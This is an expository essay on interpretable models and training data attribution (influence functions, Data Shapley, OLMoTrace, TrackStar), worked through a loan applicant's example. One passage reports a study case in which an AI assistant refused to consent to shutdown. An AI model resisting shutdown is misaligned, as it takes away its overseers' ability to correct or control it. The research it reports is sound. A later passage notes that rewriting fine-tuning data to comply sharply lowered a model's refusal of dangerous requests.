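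This seems to contradict Rudin, who wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and can't. Part of the conflict comes from how benchmarks rank models. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets hand-picked from 1,053. Pretrained models did best on small datasets, while the other methods generally did best when many versions of a model were combined, which makes the resulting model even harder to understand. They rank models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means that one model should beat the other about ten times out of eleven. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, so a ranking can have a clear leader even if a lender would hardly notice the difference in performance.

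The results are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026) compared TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes (0.842 to 0.828), but the scores varied by more than that between runs. XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of hospital records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759).

The third step of Rudin's argument looks sound for many noisy problems with a few dozen meaningful features, including many of the loan and bail decisions she has in mind. But it isn't guaranteed to hold, and the only sure way to check it for a given dataset is to build a good interpretable model and compare it with a black box. An interpretable model that matched the best black box in 2018 may no longer do so.

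### Images and text

Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate work on images and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Her theory then gives no reason to expect an equally accurate simple model. (Some noiseless tasks are easy anyway. Almost any method can recognise handwritten digits, because the digits look so different from each other.)

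For images, her group has tried to build part of the explanation into the network. Their bird classifier has an extra layer that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It weights the similarities, adds them up, and picks the species with the highest total. The classifier was about as accurate as the network it was based on, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that networks like this belong to the Rashomon set.

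Unlike a saliency map, these comparisons are part of the computation. But the network still needs many layers to work out how similar two birds' heads are, and nobody can follow those layers. Only its last step is interpretable, so the network doesn't meet the strict definition of the term. Rudin uses a broader definition, under which a model is interpretable if its form is restricted in a way that makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject. A broader definition makes it easier to find an interpretable model for every task, but it gives less assurance that a person can follow the model.

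In 2024 Rudin and colleagues made exceptions for models that are always right, tasks where nobody needs a reason (such as tracing the outline of an organ in a scan), and cases where building an interpretable model is impractical.

### Who would pay for three rules?

Even when an interpretable model is just as accurate, companies may not want to sell one. Courts pay for COMPAS, but a company would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin regards this as the main obstacle and doesn't think it can be overcome without a change of policy. Companies also have a reason to make secret models complicated, because simple ones are easy to reconstruct from their outputs.

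Companies also defend secrecy as a way to stop people from gaming the score. Rudin answers that a well-designed score measures something worth improving, so an applicant who raises it should also become a better borrower. This is a fair answer for missed payments but less convincing for the age of an account, because somebody could open an account years in advance and leave it empty. SCHUFA published its points despite this risk, though it also has data that nobody can copy from a table.

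Interpretable models can also take a lot of work and computing time to build. Someone has to decide what makes a model readable in its field, and finding the best short model is a hard computational problem. One doctor who worked with Rudin spent months adding, removing and rounding features by hand to make a scoring system. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found an "interpretability tax" in computing time, because methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train. Its tests covered 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets. No method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, so a lender may have to try several.

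These burdens are small compared with the harm of a bad bail decision. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data took 8.1 seconds to find. Researchers disagree somewhat about how good the newer methods are. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, still counts CART, a 1984 algorithm that grows a tree one question at a time, among the state-of-the-art methods. Rudin and colleagues report that CART's trees are rarely accurate enough to be in the Rashomon set. They develop the competing algorithms, so they aren't neutral, but if they are right, many disappointing results for trees come from outdated software.

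The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who led investigations at AlgorithmWatch until 2026, writes that lawmakers could oblige operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the real problem is commercial, since nobody will pay for a few conditions they can apply in their head. He made the proposal in his newsletter, Gargant'IA, on 25 November 2026, and *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the main passage.

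Rudin had suggested nearly the same rule in 2019 for certain high-stakes decisions. Under her version, a company that sold a black box would be accountable if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. Such a law would need to define "equally accurate". On the FICO data, a difference of two points could be due to chance, while a bank with millions of customers might care about a tenth of a point. The law would also have to say who must look for the interpretable model, because a company that doesn't want to find one can easily do a poor search.

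Rudin's weaker proposal, which deals with some of this, would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Companies would then have to try those methods, and anyone who got better results could criticize a careless attempt. She also suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public. She warns that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies out of useful work.

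### What a readable model leaves out

A model that people can read may still mislead them. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing an absurd estimate. The Rashomon effect can also mislead them. On the FICO data, scrambling a feature called ExternalRiskEstimate increased the error of the boosted trees by 18% but that of the additive model by only 1%, although the two were about equally accurate. The additive model hardly uses this feature, but someone who read it could not safely conclude that the feature has little to do with defaults.

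Reading a model also doesn't show whether it is fair. The rule list for Broward County doesn't mention race, but *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* found that both the list and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrests much more often for black people than for white people. An inspector can't see this disparity in the list's four lines, because it depends on how age and criminal records are distributed in the county. They have to run the list on real cases and count the errors.

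Leblanc concludes that interpretable models and post-hoc tools complement each other. An interpretable model is clear, but it isn't guaranteed to be fair or reliable, and it doesn't show everything people want to know, such as which features matter most across all applicants. Post-hoc tools can supply some of that information. They are also safer to use on an interpretable model, because the user can check the result. A clerk can compare SHAP's figure for Anna's missed payment with the penalty in the rules, but a neural network has no such rule to check against.

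This weakens the case for choosing between interpretable models and explanation tools, since the tools work on interpretable models as well as black boxes. It doesn't weaken the case for replacing a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model is available. Leblanc's list of things a readable model doesn't show also includes how much each training example influenced it, which Anna couldn't tell from her three rules either.

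## How training data influences an outcome

The direct way to find out how a past customer's record affected Anna's result would be to retrain the model without that record and see what changes. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) define influence this way, by asking what the model would have predicted if it had been trained without the example. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, this approach changes the model and keeps Anna's details the same. Researchers call the measurement of such effects training data attribution.

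### Five past customers

Suppose Anna applies to a second lender, which has had only five customers with a missed payment. Three of them defaulted and two repaid. For any applicant with a missed payment, this lender estimates the risk of default as the share of those five who defaulted, and it refuses the loan if the estimate is above 50%. Three out of five is 60%, so it refuses Anna.

If one of the defaulters had never been a customer, the lender would have four records, two of them defaults. The estimate would be 50%, which is not above the limit, and Anna would get the loan. The change of −10 percentage points is the leave-one-out effect of that defaulter's record. In symbols, it is

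f₋z(x) − f(x)

where x is Anna's application, f is the model trained on all the records, and f₋z is the model that the same learning algorithm produces without record z. For a customer who repaid, the effect is +15 points, because three of the other four defaulted.

The size of the effect depends on the rest of the data. If the lender had 5,000 such customers and 3,000 of them had defaulted, the estimate would still be 60%, but removing one defaulter would lower it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In the original data, removing any one of the three defaulters would have got Anna the loan, so she can't single out one of them as the reason for her refusal.

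### Estimating the effect without retraining

Recounting five customers takes a few seconds. A lender with a neural network and 100,000 records would have to train 100,000 more networks to get the leave-one-out effect of every record. Koh and Liang therefore turned to the influence function, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s, which estimates the effects from the model the lender already has:

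f₋z(x) − f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training records, and L(z) is the loss on record z, a measure of how badly the model does on it. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each model parameter, the rate at which the loss on z would change if that parameter rose slightly. ∇f(x) is the same kind of list for the output, and the ᵀ turns it on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number. H is the Hessian, a square table that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the equivalent of dividing by H.

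The formula can be understood by picturing the average loss as a valley. Training ends at the bottom, where the ground is level because the gradients of all the records cancel out. Removing record z takes away its contribution, ∇L(z)/n, so the old parameters now lie on a slope. The Hessian gives the curvature of the valley, and dividing the slope by the curvature estimates how far away the new bottom is. Multiplying this shift in the parameters by ∇f(x) converts it into a change in the output.

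Anna's second lender has a model with a single parameter θ, the estimate of 0.6. Since the output is θ itself, ∇f(x) is 1. Let the loss on a record be ½(y − θ)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The Hessian is then 1, and the gradient for a defaulter is θ − y = −0.4. The influence function gives

(1/5) × 1 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.08

and so predicts an estimate of 52% without that defaulter. A lender who trusted this figure would tell Anna that the refusal would have stood, when in fact she would have got the loan.

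The error arises because the formula uses the curvature of the valley with all five records included. Each record contributes a fifth of the curvature, so removing one lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Dividing 0.08 by 0.8 gives the correct answer, 0.10. With 5,000 records, the correction would be far too small to notice. Influence functions are therefore least reliable when a single record has a large effect, and even a small error can give the wrong decision for somebody close to the cut-off.

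Koh and Liang checked the estimates by retraining. For a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits from 55,000 training images, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86. When they used a loss with a sharp corner, where no proper gradient exists, the estimates were badly off until they rounded the corner. (Anna's first lender would have this problem too. It allows only whole numbers of points, so removing a record either changes nothing or makes the points jump.)

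They also used the method to trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deliberately removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving three returns among four children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many other children. The cause was not clear from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when the researchers calculated influences for one child the model had got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. This identified the records responsible for the error, but not how the model combined its features into a prediction.

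### Why single effects don't add up

Each of the three defaulters has a leave-one-out effect of −10 points on Anna's estimate. Removing two of them would leave one defaulter among three customers, so the estimate would be 33%, whereas adding up their individual effects would give 40%.

| Records removed | Estimate after a recount | Decision | Influence function's estimate | Decision it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
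| None | 60% | refuse | 60% | refuse |
| One defaulter | 50% | approve | 52% | refuse |
| One who repaid | 75% | refuse | 72% | refuse |
| Two defaulters | 33% | approve | 44% | approve |

The second removal has a larger effect than the first because each record has more influence when fewer are left. Adding the influence function's estimates for two defaulters increases the error, since the sum predicts a fall of 16 points when the real fall is nearly 27.

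Removing a group of training records can change a decision even when removing any one of them would not. If four of the five customers had defaulted, the estimate would be 80%, and removing any one defaulter would still leave it at 75%. Every record would have a leave-one-out effect of zero on the refusal. But removing three of the defaulters would lower the estimate to 50%, and Anna would get the loan. Something similar must happen with text from the web. If a hundred pages repeat the same sentence, removing one of them from the training data will hardly change a language model, even if the model could not have learned the sentence with all of them removed.

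Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared the predicted and actual effects of many kinds of groups of training examples in real datasets. The two correlated surprisingly well, even where the predictions were far from the right size. Influence functions may therefore show which of two hospitals' records affected a diagnosis more, but give a poor idea of how much either did. Koh and colleagues also showed mathematically that the correlation depends on certain conditions and need not hold for every dataset.

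### Shapley values and retrained models

Leave-one-out effects are a poor basis for paying people for their data. If two records are identical, removing either one might have no effect because the other remains, so neither owner would be paid. *Data Shapley* (2019) instead uses the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, to divide a model's performance among its training examples. Each example's value is the average improvement it brings to V(S), the performance of a model trained on the subset S, over all possible orders of adding the examples.

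The same arithmetic works for Anna's estimate, assuming the lender would guess 50% if it had no records. Averaged over every order in which the five customers could be added, each of the three defaulters raises the estimate by about 22.8 points, and each of the two customers who repaid lowers it by about 29.3. Apart from rounding, these changes add up to the 10 points between the guess of 50% and the estimate of 60%.

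As with SHAP, though, a record's value differs from the effect of removing it. Removing a defaulter lowers Anna's estimate by 10 points, but the defaulter's Shapley value is 22.8 points because it also includes what the record would have added when there were few or no others.

Another difficulty is the amount of computation, since each subset of the records would need its own model. Five records have 32 subsets, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) note that the exact calculation often takes exponential time, and propose faster approximations.

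To build a datamodel, a researcher trains many models on random selections of the training data and records what each one outputs for the case in question. The researcher then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which examples were selected, and each example's weight serves as a measure of its influence. The method is much like LIME, with training examples in place of words, except that each random selection requires training a new model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes all methods that rely on retraining as computationally demanding and hard to scale, which is why most work on large models uses gradients.

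### Influence and resemblance

The model at Anna's second lender uses only the missed payment. Two defaulters who each missed a payment, as she did, therefore have exactly the same influence on her estimate, even if one also shares her age, job and street and the other has nothing else in common with her. People often look for the source of an output by searching the training data for similar records, but here that would be misleading.

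In more complicated models, an example's appearance can even be misleading about whether it helps or harms a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, using a pretrained network for everything except the final step. Some of the training pictures that most helped it recognise one fish were of dogs.

With language models, the most direct kind of resemblance is text that matches word for word. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds such matches for OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data. OLMoTrace works through these steps:

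1. Find every stretch of the model's answer that also appears in the training data and can't be made any longer without losing the match.
2. Keep the stretches that are long or contain unusual words.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents for each one.
4. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

The largest model that OLMoTrace covers was trained on 3.2 billion documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OLMoTrace can search all of them in about four and a half seconds because its developers sorted the text in advance, like the entries in a dictionary. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open web pages from the training data that contained the same words and judge how trustworthy those pages were.

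A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also say that users should not treat the documents as citations for the answer. The model might have produced the same sentence without that page because it had learned the fact from other pages that worded it differently. Matching also misses sources that have changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. If someone renames the variables in a program, each new name interrupts the match, and the short fragments that remain occur in too many documents to identify the source.

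Resemblance to the output can still be a useful clue. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. They trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and had it write sentences. For each sentence, they gave the model one extra training step on the passage that a method ranked highest, then measured how much the sentence's probability changed. The change was 159% for BM25's choice, 4% for that of TrackStar, a method that compares gradients, and under 2% for a random passage.

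The result was different for literary style, which a model probably picks up from many passages at once. With the top 20 passages from a collection of books, BM25 produced a change of 104%, and Berdoz and colleagues' method produced 471%. Their method reverses the usual approach. It trains the model briefly on its own output, once to make the output more likely and once to make it less likely, and then finds the training passages on which the two resulting versions differ most.

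An extra training step isn't the same as removing an example, so Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the literary model without the passages each method had chosen. Removing their own method's choices lowered the probability of the outputs more than removing any other method's did. Retraining was so demanding that they could test only four outputs this way, even though the model had learned from just two million tokens.

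### The step up to large language models

Influence functions become much harder to calculate as models grow. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with seven billion parameters it would have 49 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the Hessian layer by layer, which let them apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network in earlier work had 300 million.

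One test case was an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The influence was also spread over many texts, which suggests that the model wasn't just repeating a few of them.

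These examples don't show that the model would have answered differently without the texts. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks are a poor match for the effects of retraining. The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a valley in the error landscape, but developers usually stop training large networks before that. The landscape also has flat stretches and ridges, where the calculation breaks down unless someone adjusts it. The adjusted version describes how the finished model's parameters would respond to a small nudge, which may differ a lot from the result of retraining.

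Retraining isn't a perfectly stable standard either, because two runs on the same data can give different networks if the starting values or the order of the examples differ. In a large model, these differences may change an answer more than removing a single document does.

### A test with known answers

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested influence functions on cases where they knew roughly what the functions should find. They chose properties that a model could learn from identifiable sentences. Four were points of English grammar, such as the use of "himself" in "the boy hurt himself". The rest were facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. For each property, they trained one model on the full data and another without the relevant sentences. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.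 Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each answer were among the removed sentences.

The models were small, of the same type as GPT-2 from 2019, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text. On average, sentences that carried the property had more influence than the others, but the ten most influential sentences were very mixed. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right construction. For "himself" and similar words, the best figure was 30%, whereas BM25 scored 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35% with a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% with Wikipedia.

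Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might support "the boy hurt himself", because it also connects a boy with a masculine pronoun. In the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Some of these were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think such fragments scored highly because their version of the formula adjusts for the size of each gradient, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

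Some sentences that don't state the fact may still have influenced the answer. A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France may have made the model more likely to answer "France", perhaps by teaching it something about the city. The test shows whether the sentences ranked as influential state the fact, but not how the model would answer if each of them were missing. Still, a list in which most sentences don't state the fact is of limited use to someone who wants to see where the model learned it.

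The facts were also hard to isolate. The full Wikipedia model correctly recalled 20.5% of the facts that its training text supported, and removing the relevant sentences lowered that share by only 3.2 points. The test for that model therefore uses 261 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the rankings would vary between runs.

In one comparison of three ways of handling the Hessian, the simplest, which leaves it out and compares only gradients, did worst throughout. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, did best on grammar, but TrackStar did slightly better on facts. A user who sees only one list of influential texts therefore can't tell how much of it depends on the choice of approximation.

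Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven language models. Each method uses gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model that measures similarity of meaning, or counts of shared words. Methods that use the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples, while methods that use different kinds agreed little. Agreement between different kinds varied from task to task but hardly depended on the language model.

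The methods disagree, as feature attributions do, because they measure different things under the same name. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that a complete picture may require several of them. But their comparison doesn't show which method best estimates the effect of leaving an example out of training, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting examples

If a method finds the examples behind a behaviour, changing those examples should change the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with four openly available models of one to seven billion parameters. It focused on fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from sample requests and responses. The behaviour it studied most was declining to answer questions that have no known answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

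Luo and colleagues used an influence function to pick out the 2.5% of examples that should strengthen this behaviour most and the 2.5% that should weaken it most. They then retrained the models after deleting these examples, counting them double, or keeping the requests and rewriting the responses.

Deleting the examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked well. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Both effects were considerably stronger than when randomly chosen examples were rewritten in the same way.

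A second experiment, on refusing dangerous requests, makes the contrast clear. It used HarmBench, a test of such refusals on which a higher score is better. The unchanged seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.841.

| Change to the training examples | Examples that should strengthen refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted double | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
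| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse did less damage than deleting random ones, and counting them double lowered the model's score when it should have raised it. This is direct evidence against the influence scores, which are meant to predict the effect of deletion, although the test deleted a whole group and the effects of single deletions need not add up. The rewriting results show that the chosen examples were still special. They seem to be examples whose content, if changed, would have a large effect on the model, which is useful to a developer who wants to change it. But this doesn't show that their original content caused the model's current behavior.

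The rewriting led the model to refuse more dangerous requests, but it also made the model do much worse on a test of whether models refuse harmless ones.

### Regions of a training corpus

Scores for single documents may be too noisy to interpret, so *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) averages them over large regions of the training data of OLMo3-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. An automatic classifier had sorted web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which makes 576 regions, such as questions and answers about social life. The researchers sampled 5.7 million of these documents and used TrackStar to score each region's influence on four multiple-choice tests. The tests cover everyday social situations (SocialIQA), science reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and knowledge of science and technology.

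Across the 576 regions, SocialIQA's influence scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other test, while the scores for the other three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. Documents about literature and social life had a positive influence on SocialIQA and a negative one on the other tests. The highest-scoring region was an odd one, made up of documents that the classifier had labelled as customer support about literature.

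To check whether the high-scoring documents mattered, the researchers used unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it does badly on chosen texts. This is much cheaper than training a new model without them. For each topic they compared the effect of unlearning the most influential documents with that of unlearning random documents on the same topic. The final version of the study, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the typical difference in lost accuracy:

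| Test | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning influential documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 points |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 points |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 points |

Averaging over regions clearly helped in only one of the four cases, SocialIQA. The two small positive differences could be due to chance, and for science reasoning the random documents mattered slightly more. The SocialIQA result supports a claim about kinds of text, not about any particular document.

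Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "unlearning", points out that what a model learned from a set of texts can persist as general skills or habits. Examining the model's outputs can't establish that those texts no longer influence it. The weak results on three of the tests could therefore mean either that TrackStar chose the wrong documents or that the unlearning was incomplete.

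Together, the experiments from 2026 support using these methods to find parts of a corpus that may be worth inspecting or editing, but they don't yet justify telling a user that a large language model gave a particular answer because of a particular document.

### Who can obtain these explanations

Anna's second lender could work out every leave-one-out effect by hand, since it has the five records and knows the rule it uses to calculate the estimate. Anna has neither the records nor the rule. Even if the lender published its rule and its figure of 60%, she couldn't tell whether the figure came from five customers or 5,000, so she couldn't tell whether any one of them could have made a difference.

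Most methods that use gradients need the training data, the parameters and a lot of computing power. Zhang, Deng and colleagues examined what an outsider can do without some of these. Someone who doesn't have the parameters can train a substitute model on the same data and calculate influences for that model. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general design as the original, even if its size was different. It failed when the researchers chose the design without knowing the original's, even though they could send the original unlimited inputs and train the substitute to imitate its outputs. Surprisingly, a network of the right design gave somewhat informative scores even before it was trained.

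The training data are harder to replace. Zhang, Deng and colleagues assume throughout that the outsider has the full training set, because without it there are no examples to score. An outsider without it can still try to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in the training data, but that is a different problem. A law that makes developers publish a summary of their data doesn't replace the examples, since one can't calculate a gradient for a summary.

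This excludes most language models, including many that people call open. If a developer releases the parameters but not the training text, others can run and modify the model but can't trace its answers to documents. Matlin and colleagues name only three groups of models that meet their requirements: OLMo, Pythia, and the models trained on a public collection called the Common Pile. Their study took about 37,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, though it used a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones and sampled less than half a percent of the model's documents.

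For most commercial models, then, only the developer could produce such an explanation, and outsiders would have little way to check it. This matters most when money or blame depends on the explanation. Writers and publishers might want payment in proportion to the influence of their texts, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on current methods could lead to the wrong people being paid or the wrong data being blamed.

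## Why explaining the algorithm and explaining the data's influence are different

Let A stand for the learning algorithm and D for the training data. Training produces the model f = A(D), and for an application x the model gives the output f(x). One can explain this output by way of the algorithm or by way of the data, and the two approaches hold different things fixed:

| | Explaining the algorithm | Explaining the data's influence |
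|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | The trained model, f | Anna's application, x |
| Varies | The application | The training data, and f along with them |
| Typical question | What would f have given Anna without the missed payment? | What would Anna have got if the lender had never had a certain customer? |
| What one needs | f and x | D, A and x |

Reading Anna's three rules counts as explaining the algorithm, because they give the output for every possible application at once.

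In most models, the data affect Anna's result only through f, so anyone who has f and x can calculate it without the old records. But nobody can work out the records from f, because many different sets of records would produce the same f.

The data's influence doesn't reveal the algorithm either. Anna's second lender based its estimate of 60% on five past customers with a missed payment, three of whom defaulted. Suppose another lender sorts applicants by both missed payments and income, and also has five past customers in Anna's group, three of whom defaulted. The leave-one-out effects on Anna's estimate are the same at both lenders. But if her income fell below 30,000, the second lender's estimate would stay at 60% because its model ignores income. The other lender would compare her with a different group and might put her risk at 80%. Someone with only the list of effects couldn't predict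 which would happen.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the methods for the two tasks differ in perspective more than in technique. Researchers can leave out a feature or a training record, divide credit among features or records with Shapley values, or fit a weighted sum to either. They can therefore carry an improvement from one field to the other. But sharing a calculation doesn't make the answers interchangeable. SHAP's −2.4 for Anna's missed payment and the Data Shapley value of 22.8 for a defaulter's record come from the same formula, but the first describes the influence of a feature and the second that of a training record.

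### One, both or neither

Suppose a lender buys Anna's three-rule score from a company that later goes bankrupt, and nobody can find the company's records. The clerk can still explain every decision from the rules. But nobody can trace the penalty to particular customers, even with a copy of the learning algorithm, because the training data is missing. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, calls an explanation like the clerk's, which leaves out the training, a "post-optimization explanation". MYCIN's users had a similar problem, since nobody had recorded the reasons for its rules.

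With a deep network, it can be easier to explain the data's influence than the algorithm. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on the English part of a public collection of over 10,000 conversations. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 38% to 67%. Its score for harmful answers, which another language model assigned on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then fine-tuned the original model on only the 5% of the data that one method had ranked as safest. This model also reached 67%, but its score for harmful answers was only 0.8. The comparison suggests that the rest of the data made the model slightly more harmful and no better at the test, but it doesn't show how the network turns a question into a harmful answer.

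With a nearest-neighbour model, one can explain both the algorithm and the data's influence, because the past cases are part of the computation. In the earlier example, the lender refused Anna because two of the three past customers most like her had defaulted. If the lender deletes the defaulter who matches her exactly, the next most similar customer, who repaid, takes that place, and the vote goes two to one in Anna's favour. The lender can find this leave-one-out effect by running the model again, without retraining. It can also see how a different applicant would do by comparing that applicant with the same records. But the records don't explain why the lender counts three neighbours rather than five, and counting five would have got Anna the loan.

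Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't get either explanation. They don't have the parameters or the training data, so they can't follow the computation or remove a document and retrain. They can reword a question and compare the answers, as long as the company doesn't change the model in between. This gives them a few facts about how the output depends on the input, much like the counterfactuals an applicant could collect by sending a secretive lender several versions of her form.

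### Two lenders with the same rule

Suppose a careful lender and a hasty lender each train a model on 100 past customers with a missed payment and many more without one. The careful lender picks its records at random from all its branches over ten years. The hasty lender uses whatever records one branch has on its computer, which come from a recession when the town's largest employer closed. In both sets of records, 60 of the 100 customers with a missed payment defaulted, and most of those without one repaid. Both models learn the same rule, which is to refuse anyone who missed a payment in the last year and approve everyone else.

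Anna would get the same explanation of the algorithm from either lender. Both would give her the same rule and the same counterfactual, that she would get the loan without the missed payment. SHAP would also give the same numbers if both lenders compared her with the same population. No experiment on the two models could tell them apart, because they give the same output for every input.

But only the careful lender has good grounds for its rule. Suppose that in ordinary years, 30 of every 100 such customers at the hasty lender's branch default. For every 100 it refuses, the lender then turns away 70 people who would have repaid. Its later records won't reveal this, since they cover only the applicants it approved. (It could also be lucky. If its applicants now behave like the careful lender's, its rule is just as accurate, although it had no good reason to expect that.)

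Measuring the influence of single records doesn't reveal the problem either. At both lenders, removing one defaulter lowers the estimated risk from 60% to 59.6%, because the estimate depends only on the counts. Finding the problem requires knowing where and when the hasty lender's records were made.

This limits what an inspector can learn about bias from an explanation of the algorithm. Suppose both lenders' rules also penalise people born abroad. An inspector could find the penalty by reading the rules, or by experiment if the models were black boxes. But the penalty might reflect a pattern among borrowers everywhere, or it might exist only because many customers of one struggling branch were born abroad. The explanation would be the same either way, so an inspector who relied on it alone would have to pass or fail both lenders. To treat them differently, the inspector would need the history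 of the records, or a trial in which the hasty lender approved some applicants it would normally refuse and waited to see who repaid. An inspector who thinks birthplace should never count could reject both rules without looking at any data.

### Why a readable rule may lack a justification

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two complaints about machine learning that people often conflate. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous and complex for people to understand. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't make sense of the statistical relationships behind them. A clear description of the rules addresses inscrutability, but a nonintuitive model needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are.

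Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually fill this gap with intuition. Their example is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained on records of pneumonia patients, which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying. This was true of the records, because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got faster, more focused treatment. Because the model was readable, experts could see that something had gone wrong. But they point out that if the model had linked the risk to skin cancer instead, even an expert might not have known whether the link was an accident of the data or a real pattern that nobody had noticed before.

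Intuition can also make people too confident. When Selbst and Barocas wrote about the classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves, they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow. They concluded that the story would have been equally convincing if the animals had been swapped.

The hasty lender's rule is a harder case than the ones they discuss because it is intuitive. Most people expect someone who has missed a payment to be a greater risk, so few would ask where the rule came from. The remedy they propose would still help. They want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A note of which branch supplied the lender's records, and in which years, might be enough to raise doubts.

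Zednik reaches a related conclusion using four questions from the vision researcher David Marr: what a system does, why it does it, how it does it and where in the hardware this happens. The clerk who enters Anna's details mostly needs to know what the system does. Its creators need to know how it works, and sometimes where in the hardware. Applicants, regulators and the managers who act on a score mostly want to know why the system does what it does. For Zednik, answering them means relating the model's behaviour to a regularity in the world, either where the model learned or where people use it. He describes this as "looking out" of the system, while explaining how it works requires looking inside.

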